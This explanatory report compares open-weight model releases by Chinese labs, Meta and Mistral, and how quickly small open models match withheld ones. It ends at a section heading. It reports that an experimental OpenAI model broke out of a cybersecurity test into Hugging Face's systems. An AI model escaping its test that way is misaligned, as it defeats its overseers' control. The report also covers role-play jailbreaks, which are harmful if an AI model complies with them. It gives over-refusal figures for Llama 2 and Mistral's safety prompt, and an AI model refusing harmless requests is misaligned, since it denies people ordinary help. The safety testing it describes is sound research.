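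These companies may worry less about misuse, but that cannot fully explain their openness, since Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until its safety evaluations were complete. They also had commercial reasons to be open. A newcomer with few customers abroad has less revenue to lose by giving a model away, and foreign companies that would hesitate to send data to a server in China can run the weights themselves. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed would protect a company only temporarily, and that openness earned respect and helped attract talented people.

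A developer can open a flagship model and still earn revenue from it. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Lambert explains that developers use such terms to get a share of the revenue from those sales. DeepSeek uses the MIT license, which has no such requirement.

These Chinese releases also affect what Western developers can achieve by withholding their models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors from getting similar capabilities elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for models that the Chinese ones match, but it doesn't apply to a closed flagship that is still well ahead of them, whose release would add the most risk.

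### Meta closes its flagship

Meta's record since 2025 is the best available test of the two explanations because the company changed its policy. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. The Decoder reported that Muse Spark, launched in 2026, was Meta's first frontier model without open weights. Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that combines many capability tests, which placed it among the top five models. The Llama 4 models, which Meta opened in April 2025, scored 18 and 13.

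Meta released its models openly while they were well behind and stopped when it had one that could compete. This fits a commercial explanation well, since few customers would have paid for a model that scored 18. It also fits a safety explanation, because a model that scores 52 can do more harm. Meta's next actions help a little to distinguish the two explanations.

When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, it also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered. Nolan suggested that Meta might be trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to demand from companies that faced surging costs for running AI and wanted control over the models they used. Zuckerberg made a political case for strong American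 open models that could compete with Chinese ones. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warned against concentrating AI in a few institutions.

Meta kept the promise on October 15, but a few days earlier it had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it did not open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said safety and capability were the reasons Meta generally did not open its strongest models. Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026) quoted the statement in Chinese, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, gave the two reasons as security and performance. Wang did not explain why capability was a reason. He may have meant that stronger models are more dangerous, or that Meta wanted to keep its best technology to itself.

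The open version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's risk framework. Lambert thinks it is very likely a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that the extra training lowered its score on the capability index by only one point. Meta responded to safety concerns by changing the model before release rather than withholding it.

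The license for Muse Spark Open protects Meta's revenue. A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". Kitson suggests Meta may also have wanted exemptions from some documentation requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Those exemptions are for truly open-source models, and Lambert does not consider Muse Spark Open one, so Meta may not get them.

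In mid-October 2026, the leading developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Leading closed model | Open-weight models | License for the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | gpt-oss, 21 and 117 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4, up to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | None | None |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion; Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer; custom for Spark |
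| Moonshot AI | None; its flagship is open | Kimi K3 | Custom, with a revenue condition |
| Z.AI | None; its flagship is open | GLM-5.3 | Custom, with a security review above a $10 billion threshold |

OpenAI's and Google's open models are still small. Meta now opens a model 27 times the size of Glimmer, and decides which models to open by how capable they are compared with its best. This is the relative version of the presumption with capability in place of size, and it has the same weakness.

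### How much safety explains

No developer has published the internal discussions that would show how much each motive counted. The companies' actions suggest that they chose which models to open mostly for commercial reasons, and that safety had more influence on when and how they opened them.

OpenAI's 2024 comment is strong evidence that commercial motives helped keep large models closed. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that even its most capable models at the time were "not rated as especially risky", so losing control over safeguards would have limited consequences. It kept GPT-4 closed anyway. OpenAI did have a narrower safety reason, because it could cut off abusers such as the state-backed hackers. But it had released GPT-2 in full despite concerns about propaganda and spam, when it had no paid API to protect. Differences between companies also support the commercial explanation. Meta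 opened its largest models when it wasn't selling access to them, and Chinese developers looking for customers opened theirs.

Commercial motives don't explain every decision. Meta had no obvious financial reason to hold back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 while giving away the better 70-billion-parameter one. It held back the mid-sized model because it was untested. OpenAI lost time in a race with Chinese competitors by delaying gpt-oss, and it tested the larger gpt-oss model before publishing it. Both companies made concessions to safety, and neither assumed that a model was safe because it was small.

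The safety case for closed flagships has also become stronger. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, as Hall recounts. A company that keeps the weights of such a model to itself in late 2026 has a much better safety reason than OpenAI had for GPT-3. (Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyze some of the malicious code.)

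A company's reasons for keeping a dangerous model closed do not show that the models it opens are harmless. Developers chose small models for release largely because they were cheap to run, useful to researchers and unlikely to take customers away from a flagship model. A long record of such releases is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the small models and found them safe.

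## Mistral 7B's release without moderation

In late September 2023, Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link lets a file-sharing program find a file on the computers of people who already have it and copy it from them. Nobody can take such a file down as long as one person keeps sharing it, which is why 404 Media called the model "undeletable" in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. Mistral released the model all at once, although it was nearly five times the size of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in four stages over nine months.

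The license, Apache 2.0, sets no limits on use or reproduction beyond attribution, as The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) noted. Meta had attached an acceptable use policy to Llama 2 two months earlier, but Mistral attached none, so it had no contractual grounds to object if someone misused the model.

*Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral AI's release page for the model, gives scores for reasoning, general knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and programming, but none for safety. Meta had just held back its 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it had not finished red-teaming the model. Mistral advertised its own model as a match for the 34-billion-parameter version of the previous Llama and did not mention red-teaming.

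### What the two versions would answer

Mistral released two versions of the model. The base model was trained only to continue text and not to refuse requests, which is normal for a model that developers adapt for their own uses. Mistral fine-tuned it on public datasets of instructions and answers to make the second version, Mistral 7B Instruct, which could respond to users' questions. The company presented Instruct as a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to adapt, and described no training to make Instruct refuse harmful requests.

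Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher at Bocconi University, soon published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media drew on his list and ran its own tests. The model helped with violence, suicide and illegal drugs, and it argued for ethnic cleansing and racial discrimination. 404 Media named the base model, but the answers probably came from Instruct, the version Röttger and his coauthors tested in their research.

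Mistral 7B Instruct refused some requests, but inconsistently. It answered 404 Media's question about attacking a stranger, but refused one about beating a spouse and suggested seeing a therapist. It may have learned these refusals from its public training data, since Mistral reported no safety training that would explain them.

A list of bad answers doesn't show how often a model gives them. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Instruct 200 unsafe questions. It fully refused 23.5%, partly refused 12.5% and answered the other 64%. GPT-4 fully answered one of the 200, and the largest Llama 2 chat model answered none. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, which Röttger also helped write, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave Instruct 100 blunt requests about subjects such as suicide, fraud and child abuse. Trained annotators judged 49% of its responses unsafe.

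### The notice and the dispute over silence

After Röttger posted his findings, Mistral added a few sentences to the release page, saying that Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. 404 Media worked out this sequence from an archived copy of the page. Röttger and colleagues had also sent unsafe answers directly to Mistral, and they report that the notice followed shortly afterwards. Mistral AI's model card for Instruct, *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, has the same notice, and *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* has a similar one for the base model.

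Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned" in Mistral's public communications, so the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them. He argued that if Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. He thought a well-funded company had a particular duty to be open about this when offering an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety as a key principle.

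Arthur Mensch, Mistral's cofounder and chief executive, defended the release at a conference on October 4, saying "It was not a mistake," according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to make a model safe was to build one that could answer anything and then instruct it about what to avoid. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. He therefore held application developers responsible for safe distribution, though he accepted that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for adding guardrails. He took the comparison further in a podcast interview that December, arguing that there was no point in regulating a mathematical tool that was neutral in itself. The interview was later republished in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*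 (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024).

This division of responsibility makes sense when a business builds a chatbot for its customers. It works less well when someone runs Instruct at home, because there is no application maker to add safeguards. Mensch's defense also does little to answer Röttger, because application makers can add missing safeguards only if they know they are missing. If Mistral left them out on purpose, it could have published its notice on the first day.

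At launch, Mistral made a broader case for openness in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It called community development the surest way to fight "censorship and bias", and objected that a company selling access through an API controls what its customers' products can write. It argued that customers who had the weights could choose their own guardrails and editorial tone, and that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws and use them to detect misinformation. The statement was also a business pitch. Mistral wanted to offer an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" and planned to sell proprietary models alongside the free ones.

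The argument about audits was partly right. Röttger found the problem quickly and without needing Mistral's permission, and the company responded. But he and his coauthors asked GPT-4 the same questions through OpenAI's API, so this kind of audit did not require the weights. OpenAI could also have changed GPT-4 after a bad result, while Mistral could only edit its web pages.

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, praised the release on Twitter. Advocates of open models argued that language models only present information already on the internet, and that users should be free to set their own limits. 404 Media accepted that the information is already online but noted that search engines have limits too. When its reporter asked Google about killing a spouse, the first result was a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral's model answered the question.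 The supporters' argument is strong for people determined to find the information, since they can get it elsewhere, but weaker for someone in a crisis, who might be better served by the hotline.

Mistral's supporters were right that refusals have a cost. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions in Röttger and colleagues' test. One of them was where to buy a can of Coke. Instruct fully refused two of the 250. Clark, in *Import AI 342*, described "zero safety attempts" by Mistral but also passed on reports that its models were far more helpful than Llama 2 as a result. (He had by then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

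### An optional guardrail

In October, *Mistral 7B*, a paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Mistral, proposed two safety measures. The first was a four-sentence system prompt instructing the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With this prompt, Instruct declined all 175 harmful questions in the company's own test. The paper gives no figure for the model without the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the prompt achieved. Mistral offered the answers only "on demand", according to documentation quoted in *On-demand answers available?*, a Hugging Face post by Quetzalcoatl-homotopy asking how to get them.

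Outside researchers tested the same prompt and found that it helped a great deal but did not work every time.

| Test of Mistral 7B Instruct | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 175 harmful questions, share answered (Jiang and colleagues) | Not reported | 0% |
| 200 unsafe questions, share fully answered (Röttger and colleagues) | 64% | 3.5% |
| 100 unsafe requests, share of unsafe responses (Vidgen and colleagues) | 49% | 10% |
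| 250 harmless questions, share fully or partly refused (Röttger and colleagues) | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| Chat quality, out of 10 (Jiang and colleagues) | 6.84 | 6.58 |

The prompt reduced general chat quality only slightly but made Instruct much more likely to refuse harmless questions. It also worked inconsistently, with the model refusing to justify discrimination against some groups but readily justifying it against others.

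The larger weakness is that anyone who runs the weights can leave out the system prompt. The prompt helps a company that wants a well-behaved chatbot, and Jiang and colleagues recommended it for "front-facing applications", but it does not stop someone who wants harmful answers. Meta had trained the Llama 2 chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and Röttger and colleagues found that the largest one still fully refused 97.5% of unsafe questions without a system prompt. Users would have to fine-tune the model to undo that training, whereas Mistral reported no such training for Instruct.

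The other measure uses Instruct as a moderator, with a prompt that makes it classify a request or an answer as acceptable, or else as illegal, hateful or violent, or unqualified professional advice. In Mistral's test, 99.4% of the texts that the model passed were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of the acceptable texts. Given 1,000 acceptable texts and 1,000 harmful ones, a moderator with those scores would wrongly block 44 and let about 6 harmful ones through. Vidgen and colleagues got worse results when they tried five automatic filters, including Mistral's moderation prompt, on the responses they had collected. The best filter, which used GPT-4, was right 89% of the time.

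### Whether size mattered to either side

Mistral presented the model's small size as an advantage in speed and cost, and did not use it to defend the release. It also said that on reasoning tests the model equaled a Llama 2 model more than three times as large, which would have made it awkward to argue that 7 billion parameters were too few to do harm.

Röttger objected to the company's silence about safety. He called Mistral 7B "a big model" that many people were likely to use, but his criticism did not depend on its size either. Neither side had measured how much real harm a model of this size could do.

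Size was a poor predictor of refusals. Vidgen and colleagues tested five open models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, and their rates of unsafe responses ranged from 0% for Llama 2 to 69% for Dolly. They also tested two versions of Zephyr, a chat model that other developers built from Mistral 7B, which gave unsafe responses to 9% and 36% of the requests, compared with 49% for Instruct. All three models have the same base and size, so the differences come from fine-tuning.

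These tests measure whether a model will attempt an answer, and a bad answer may be useless. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt as compliance, however inaccurate. A model's size could still affect how useful its harmful answers are, but the tests of Mistral 7B did not measure that.

### Later models and safety tools

Mistral released its next open model in much the same way, again under the Apache 2.0 license. In December 2023 it posted a torrent of Mixtral 8x7B, which was about six times as large, and published a full description three days later (Willison, 2023). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed that the model seemingly had "no safety guardrails", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance*. Mistral evidently did not think a larger model needed a more cautious release, though it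 kept a stronger model, Mistral-medium, closed and offered it through a new API.

Mistral's practice changed more from 2024 on, starting with the models and services it hosted itself. The industry consortium MLCommons gave Mistral Large, released in February 2024, its second-highest safety grade, "Very Good" (*Mistralai Mistral Large 2402*). Mistral later began selling a moderation service based on Ministral 8B, one of its small models. It also committed to combating child abuse material throughout its AI systems. Vidgen and colleagues had found that Mistral 7B Instruct responded unsafely to 35% of their requests on that subject.

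Mistral still published little about its testing, however. For Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no published risk evaluations, no thresholds for unacceptable risk, and no results on whether any safeguards worked. Röttger's 2023 complaint would have applied to this model too. The same month, Enkrypt AI (2025) reported that 68% of its harmful prompts drew unsafe content from two Mistral models. Enkrypt sells AI safety products, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its figure is also not comparable with the 49% for Mistral 7B because the prompts were different.

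By 2026, Mistral's models were refusing most plainly harmful requests. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that two of that year's models refused 93% to 97% of forbidden prompts, about as many as competing models did. But every recent Mistral model in the test, from 3 billion parameters up to the company's largest, complied when the tester asked it to play a character. The 3-billion-parameter model did no better than the larger ones, which suggests that small size does not protect against this kind of failure.

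Mistral has also kept Mensch's promise to supply tools. Mistral AI's current catalog, *Models Overview*, has a category for moderation and safety models. In 2026 the company released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. It is optional, as the four-sentence prompt of 2023 was. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

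## How small open models overtook withheld ones

Mistral advertised its first model by naming larger models it matched. Other developers of small models do the same, and the models on their comparison charts keep getting stronger. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and never released the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, citing misuse among its reasons. If an open model a fraction of their size now matches these models, its size alone is no reason to call it safe. Its developer would need another reason, such as evidence that the older models never posed much danger.

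Developers often announce that an open model has matched the test score of an earlier model with more parameters. But they seldom test both models under the same conditions, and different conditions can account for a gap of a few points.

### Three OpenAI models on one exam

MMLU is the most convenient shared test because scores exist for all three OpenAI models. Its questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% on average. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published the exam in 2020, reported 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 in its GPT-4 technical report. The first three rows of the table compare these results with Meta's scores for its own Llama models, and the last two rows add cases from 2026.

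| Earlier model | Smaller open model | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Delay | Differences in settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (February 2019) | Llama 3.2 1B, 1.2 billion (September 2024) | MMLU | 32.4 | 49.3 | 5 years 7 months | GPT-2 fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions; Llama shown five examples |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (June 2020) | Llama 3.2 1B, 1.2 billion (September 2024) | MMLU | 43.9 | 49.3 | 4 years 3 months | Five examples each; only Llama trained to follow instructions |
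| GPT-3.5, size undisclosed (November 2022) | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 billion (July 2024) | MMLU | 70.0 | About 69 | 1 year 8 months | Five examples each |
| Gemma 3 27B, 27 billion (2025) | Gemma 4 E2B, 5.1 billion (2026) | GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | About a year | Only Gemma 4 reasons in writing before it answers |
| gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-9B, 9 billion (by March 2026) | MMLU-Pro | 80.8 | 82.5 | About 7 months | Both scores come from Qwen's developer |

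The delays are upper limits, since other small models may have reached the same scores sooner, and at least one did for GPT-3. In February 2023, 32 months after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama beat GPT-3 on most tests, including MMLU. That model was 13 times smaller than GPT-3. Llama 3.2 1B, which is 142 times smaller than GPT-3, passed GPT-3's MMLU score 19 months later.

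Llama 3.2 1B is only about a fifth smaller than GPT-2, so comparing them mainly shows how much models of roughly the same size have improved, rather than how far models have shrunk. The difference in settings favored GPT-2, which was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, yet it scored only seven points above guessing. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) starts its study of open models with the first Llama because most earlier ones also could not score meaningfully on MMLU and similar tests.

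MMLU also doesn't measure the ability to write convincing text, which is what worried OpenAI in 2019. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on far more text than GPT-2 and very likely writes at least as fluently.

The result in the third row is closer, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring about a point below GPT-3.5. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-3.5's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much smaller Llama is. The evidence from later models is clearer. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has 8 billion total parameters, scores 76.6% on MMMLU, a multilingual version of the exam. It reasons in writing before it answers, which GPT-3.5 did not do in OpenAI's test.

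### Gemma 4 E2B against Gemma 3 27B

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, "roughly matches" the previous generation's largest model with a tenth of the parameters. Both models are open, so this is evidence of how quickly models are improving more than of an open model overtaking a withheld one.

The claim depends partly on how parameters are counted. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and according to Google DeepMind's model card, the model has 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total. Most of the difference lies in large tables that supply each layer with a few numbers for every token. Google leaves these tables out of the effective count because looking up an entry takes very little computation. E2B is about 12 times smaller than Gemma 3 27B by effective parameters, but only about five times smaller by total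 parameters.

The results also vary a good deal from test to test.

| Test | Subject | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| MATH-Vision | Mathematics with images | 52.4 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Work on a command line | 3.0 | 4.0 |
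| MMMLU | Academic subjects in many languages | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| MMMU Pro | Academic questions with images | 44.2 | 49.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, harder than MMLU | 60.0 | 67.6 |

E2B scores clearly higher than Gemma 3 in mathematics and programming, where working through a problem step by step helps most, but lower on the broad academic exams. Part of its advantage comes from Gemma 4's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Google used this mode for the E2B tests, while the model card marks the Gemma 3 scores "no think".

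The comparison favors E2B as a measure of capability per parameter, because E2B spends extra computation on each answer. A safety clearance should still use the higher score, because the clearance concerns what someone can do with a downloaded model, and any user can switch thinking on. E2B is also far easier to run. Google DeepMind reports that the weights of a text-only E2B, compressed for phones, fill 0.8 GB of memory. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model need 13.5 GB at 4 bits each.

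Google also reports ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. E2B does not appear in its table, but the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 1451, compared with 1366 for Gemma 3 27B. On Arena's Elo scale, an 85-point lead means people should prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. This is a solid improvement for a model of nearly the same size, but less dramatic than the mathematics scores suggest.

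The 31-billion-parameter model also tied with Kimi K2.5 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. But Kimi uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the two models do a similar amount of computation per token. Kimi mainly needs much more memory.

### The small Qwen models

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, compared its small Qwen3.5 models with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. On MMLU-Pro, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 82.5 and the 4-billion-parameter version 79.1, against 80.8 for OpenAI's model. VentureBeat reported that the 9-billion-parameter version also led on GPQA Diamond, by 81.7 to 80.1.

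Qwen3.5-9B has one-thirteenth as many total parameters as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so it needs less memory. Memory usually determines whether a model fits on a laptop. Qwen3.5-9B does more computation per token, however, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token.

gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a paid model whose weights OpenAI has withheld. A model that equals gpt-oss-120b is therefore probably close to o4-mini too, although each approximate match adds some error.

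Qwen's developer has an interest in reporting high scores, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, checked some of the Qwen3.5 results on MMMU-Pro. It measured 69% for the 9-billion-parameter model, close to the developer's 70.1%, and 65% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The developer evidently did not exaggerate the 9-billion-parameter model's score, although a model tuned to a public test would score well no matter who ran it.

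The smallest Qwen models can be compared under more equal settings, because Qwen tested two generations on MMLU-Pro without thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 40.2, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, released less than a year later, scored about 55. The difference in size is too small to explain much of that gain.

Alibaba released its newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on December 4, 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment. Its name gives 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* attributes the difference to about 20 billion parameters of lookup tables and 2 billion that help the model predict several tokens at once. Both figures can describe the same download because developers now have some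 freedom to choose which parameters they count.

According to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), Alibaba's open 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model scored 25 at its highest reasoning setting on Artificial Analysis's index of many capability tests. That was the best score of any model under 150 billion parameters. It beat the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.2-air, which scored 23, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28. Qwen3.8-27B, the previous favorite among small Qwen models, scored 20. The new model has more total parameters than Qwen3.8-27B, so its lead there is not a case of a smaller model overtaking a larger one, but it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Less than three weeks earlier, Alibaba had announced its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept it closed.

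### How capability density is computed

A list of crossings can mislead because people notice the most striking ones. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, wanted to measure the trend across many models. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it actually has:

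ρ = N̂(S) ÷ N

Here S is the model's test score, N is its actual size and N̂(S) is its "effective" size. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Finding the effective size for a given score is difficult. Training reference models at every size would cost too much, and the small ones mostly guess on exams, so their scores are not very informative. Xiao and colleagues instead related size to loss, then loss to score. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, and it falls smoothly even while a model is too weak to pass any test.

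1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on worked answers to the test questions and fitted the curve L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the fit determines.

2. They fitted a second curve from loss to score, using stronger models that could answer some of the questions: S = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d. This curve is S-shaped. It stays near the guessing score d when loss is high, climbs as loss falls, and levels off near the maximum, c + d. (The constant γ is negative, so lower loss gives a higher score.)

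3. To find a model's effective size, they ran both curves backward. The second curve converts the model's score into a loss, L̂ = l − (1/γ) ln(c/(S − d) − 1). The first converts that loss into a size, N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β))/a)^(−1/α), with the amount of training text, D₀, fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

Because the density measure assumes a fixed amount of training text, a model can gain density by training on more. Xiao and colleagues credit much of the improvement to larger and cleaner datasets. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Higher density therefore does not necessarily mean developers found a cleverer design.

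The researchers computed the density of 29 open base models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln(2) ÷ A, or 95 days. Xiao and colleagues call this trend the densing law. A later version of the study covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

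The line follows the best model at each date, and most models fall below it. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B were less dense than the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta compressed to make them. They suspect that such compressed models often get too little further training. Llama 3.2 1B still scored higher than GPT-3.

Because the trend follows the best models, it is also sensitive to inflated scores. If a developer trains a model on questions like those in the tests, the model's density rises and may raise the whole trend line. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models too closely to benchmarks, and that test questions sometimes end up in training data. Their affiliation with MiniCPM also matters, because its models have some of the highest densities. Benjamin and Lawrence, who examined a related paper, called the densing law study "very suspect"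 but did not explain why.

The reference curve is another source of uncertainty. For the first step, which links size to loss, Xiao and colleagues trained no model with as many as 1 billion parameters, yet they use the curve to estimate effective sizes many times larger. They tested the second step, which links loss to score, by fitting it to models below 4 billion parameters and predicting the scores of two much larger ones. The predictions were good, which supports the second step but doesn't show that the first holds at large sizes.

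### From a doubling time to next year's model

If density doubles every T months, the size needed for a given score halves in the same time. After t months, a score that once took N₀ parameters takes

N = N₀ × 2^(−t/T)

With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves 12 ÷ 3.5 = 3.43 times a year, which is a 10.8-fold reduction (2^3.43). If a 7-billion-parameter model is among the best for its size, matching its score a year later should take 7 ÷ 10.8 = 0.65 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights would shrink from 3.5 GB to about 0.33 GB.

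| Source of the estimate | Rate | Reduction in one year | Size needed to match a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 29 models | Halves every 95 days | 14.3 times | 0.49 billion |
| Later version, 51 models | Halves every 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 0.65 billion |
| Puri, over 5,000 models | Tenfold in a year | 10 times | 0.70 billion |

Puri's tenfold fall amounts to halving every 3.6 months, which is close to the later version of the densing law. His method was simpler and needed no reference models. At each date, he took all the models that exceeded a given average score and noted their 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller. He repeated this for average scores from 30% to 50% and for each of the six tests separately, and sizes fell in every case. Using the 25th percentile instead of the smallest model made his result less dependent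 on a single suspicious score.

The agreement between the two studies is still weaker confirmation than it looks, because both drew on open models from roughly the same years and shared two tests, BBH and MATH. If developers tuned their models to those tests, both estimates would be too high. Puri's paper dates from January 2026, but his data appear to end around May 2025, so neither study covers the latest models.

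The Gemma models allow a rough check of the 3.5-month rate on newer models. At that rate, a model with 2.5 billion parameters should match Gemma 3 27B about a year after its release. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters, close to the prediction, but its total of 5.1 billion is twice the prediction, and it matches the larger model only on some tests. Two Meta models that overtook GPT-3 suggest a slower rate. The first had 13 billion parameters and the second, 19 months later, had 1.23 billion, which means the size halved every 5.6 months, although neither was necessarily the smallest model that could have overtaken GPT-3.

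Other measures of efficiency have also improved quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This is compatible with a tenfold reduction in model size, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on 1.7 times as many tokens, needs about a sixth of the compute.

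The trend becomes unreliable when extended very far. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023. At the 3.5-month rate, a model with 5.6 million parameters should have matched it by September 2026. That is about the size of the smallest reference model that Xiao and colleagues trained, and models that small can do little more than guess. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has 800 million parameters. There must be a size below which no amount of better training helps, and a doubling time measured over two years does not show what it is.

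### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one consumer graphics card matched the best model of any kind 6 to 12 months later, according to a copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, and the models had at most 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB.

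This is a harder standard than a fixed score, because the frontier keeps rising while the small models catch up. It also bears more directly on withheld models, because a company that keeps its flagship closed for safety can expect a model with similar benchmark scores to run on a gaming computer within about a year. GPT-3's lead lasted much longer, until Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama overtook it after 32 months.

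Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeats the finding about consumer cards. Epoch's newer estimates cover open models of every size, including those too large for a home computer. *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months since January 2026. In October 2026, Epoch found a longer lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3. Models small enough for one card presumably trail by more, so even an accurate current average would not measure how long a particular dangerous skill takes to reach them.

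### Which crossings hold up
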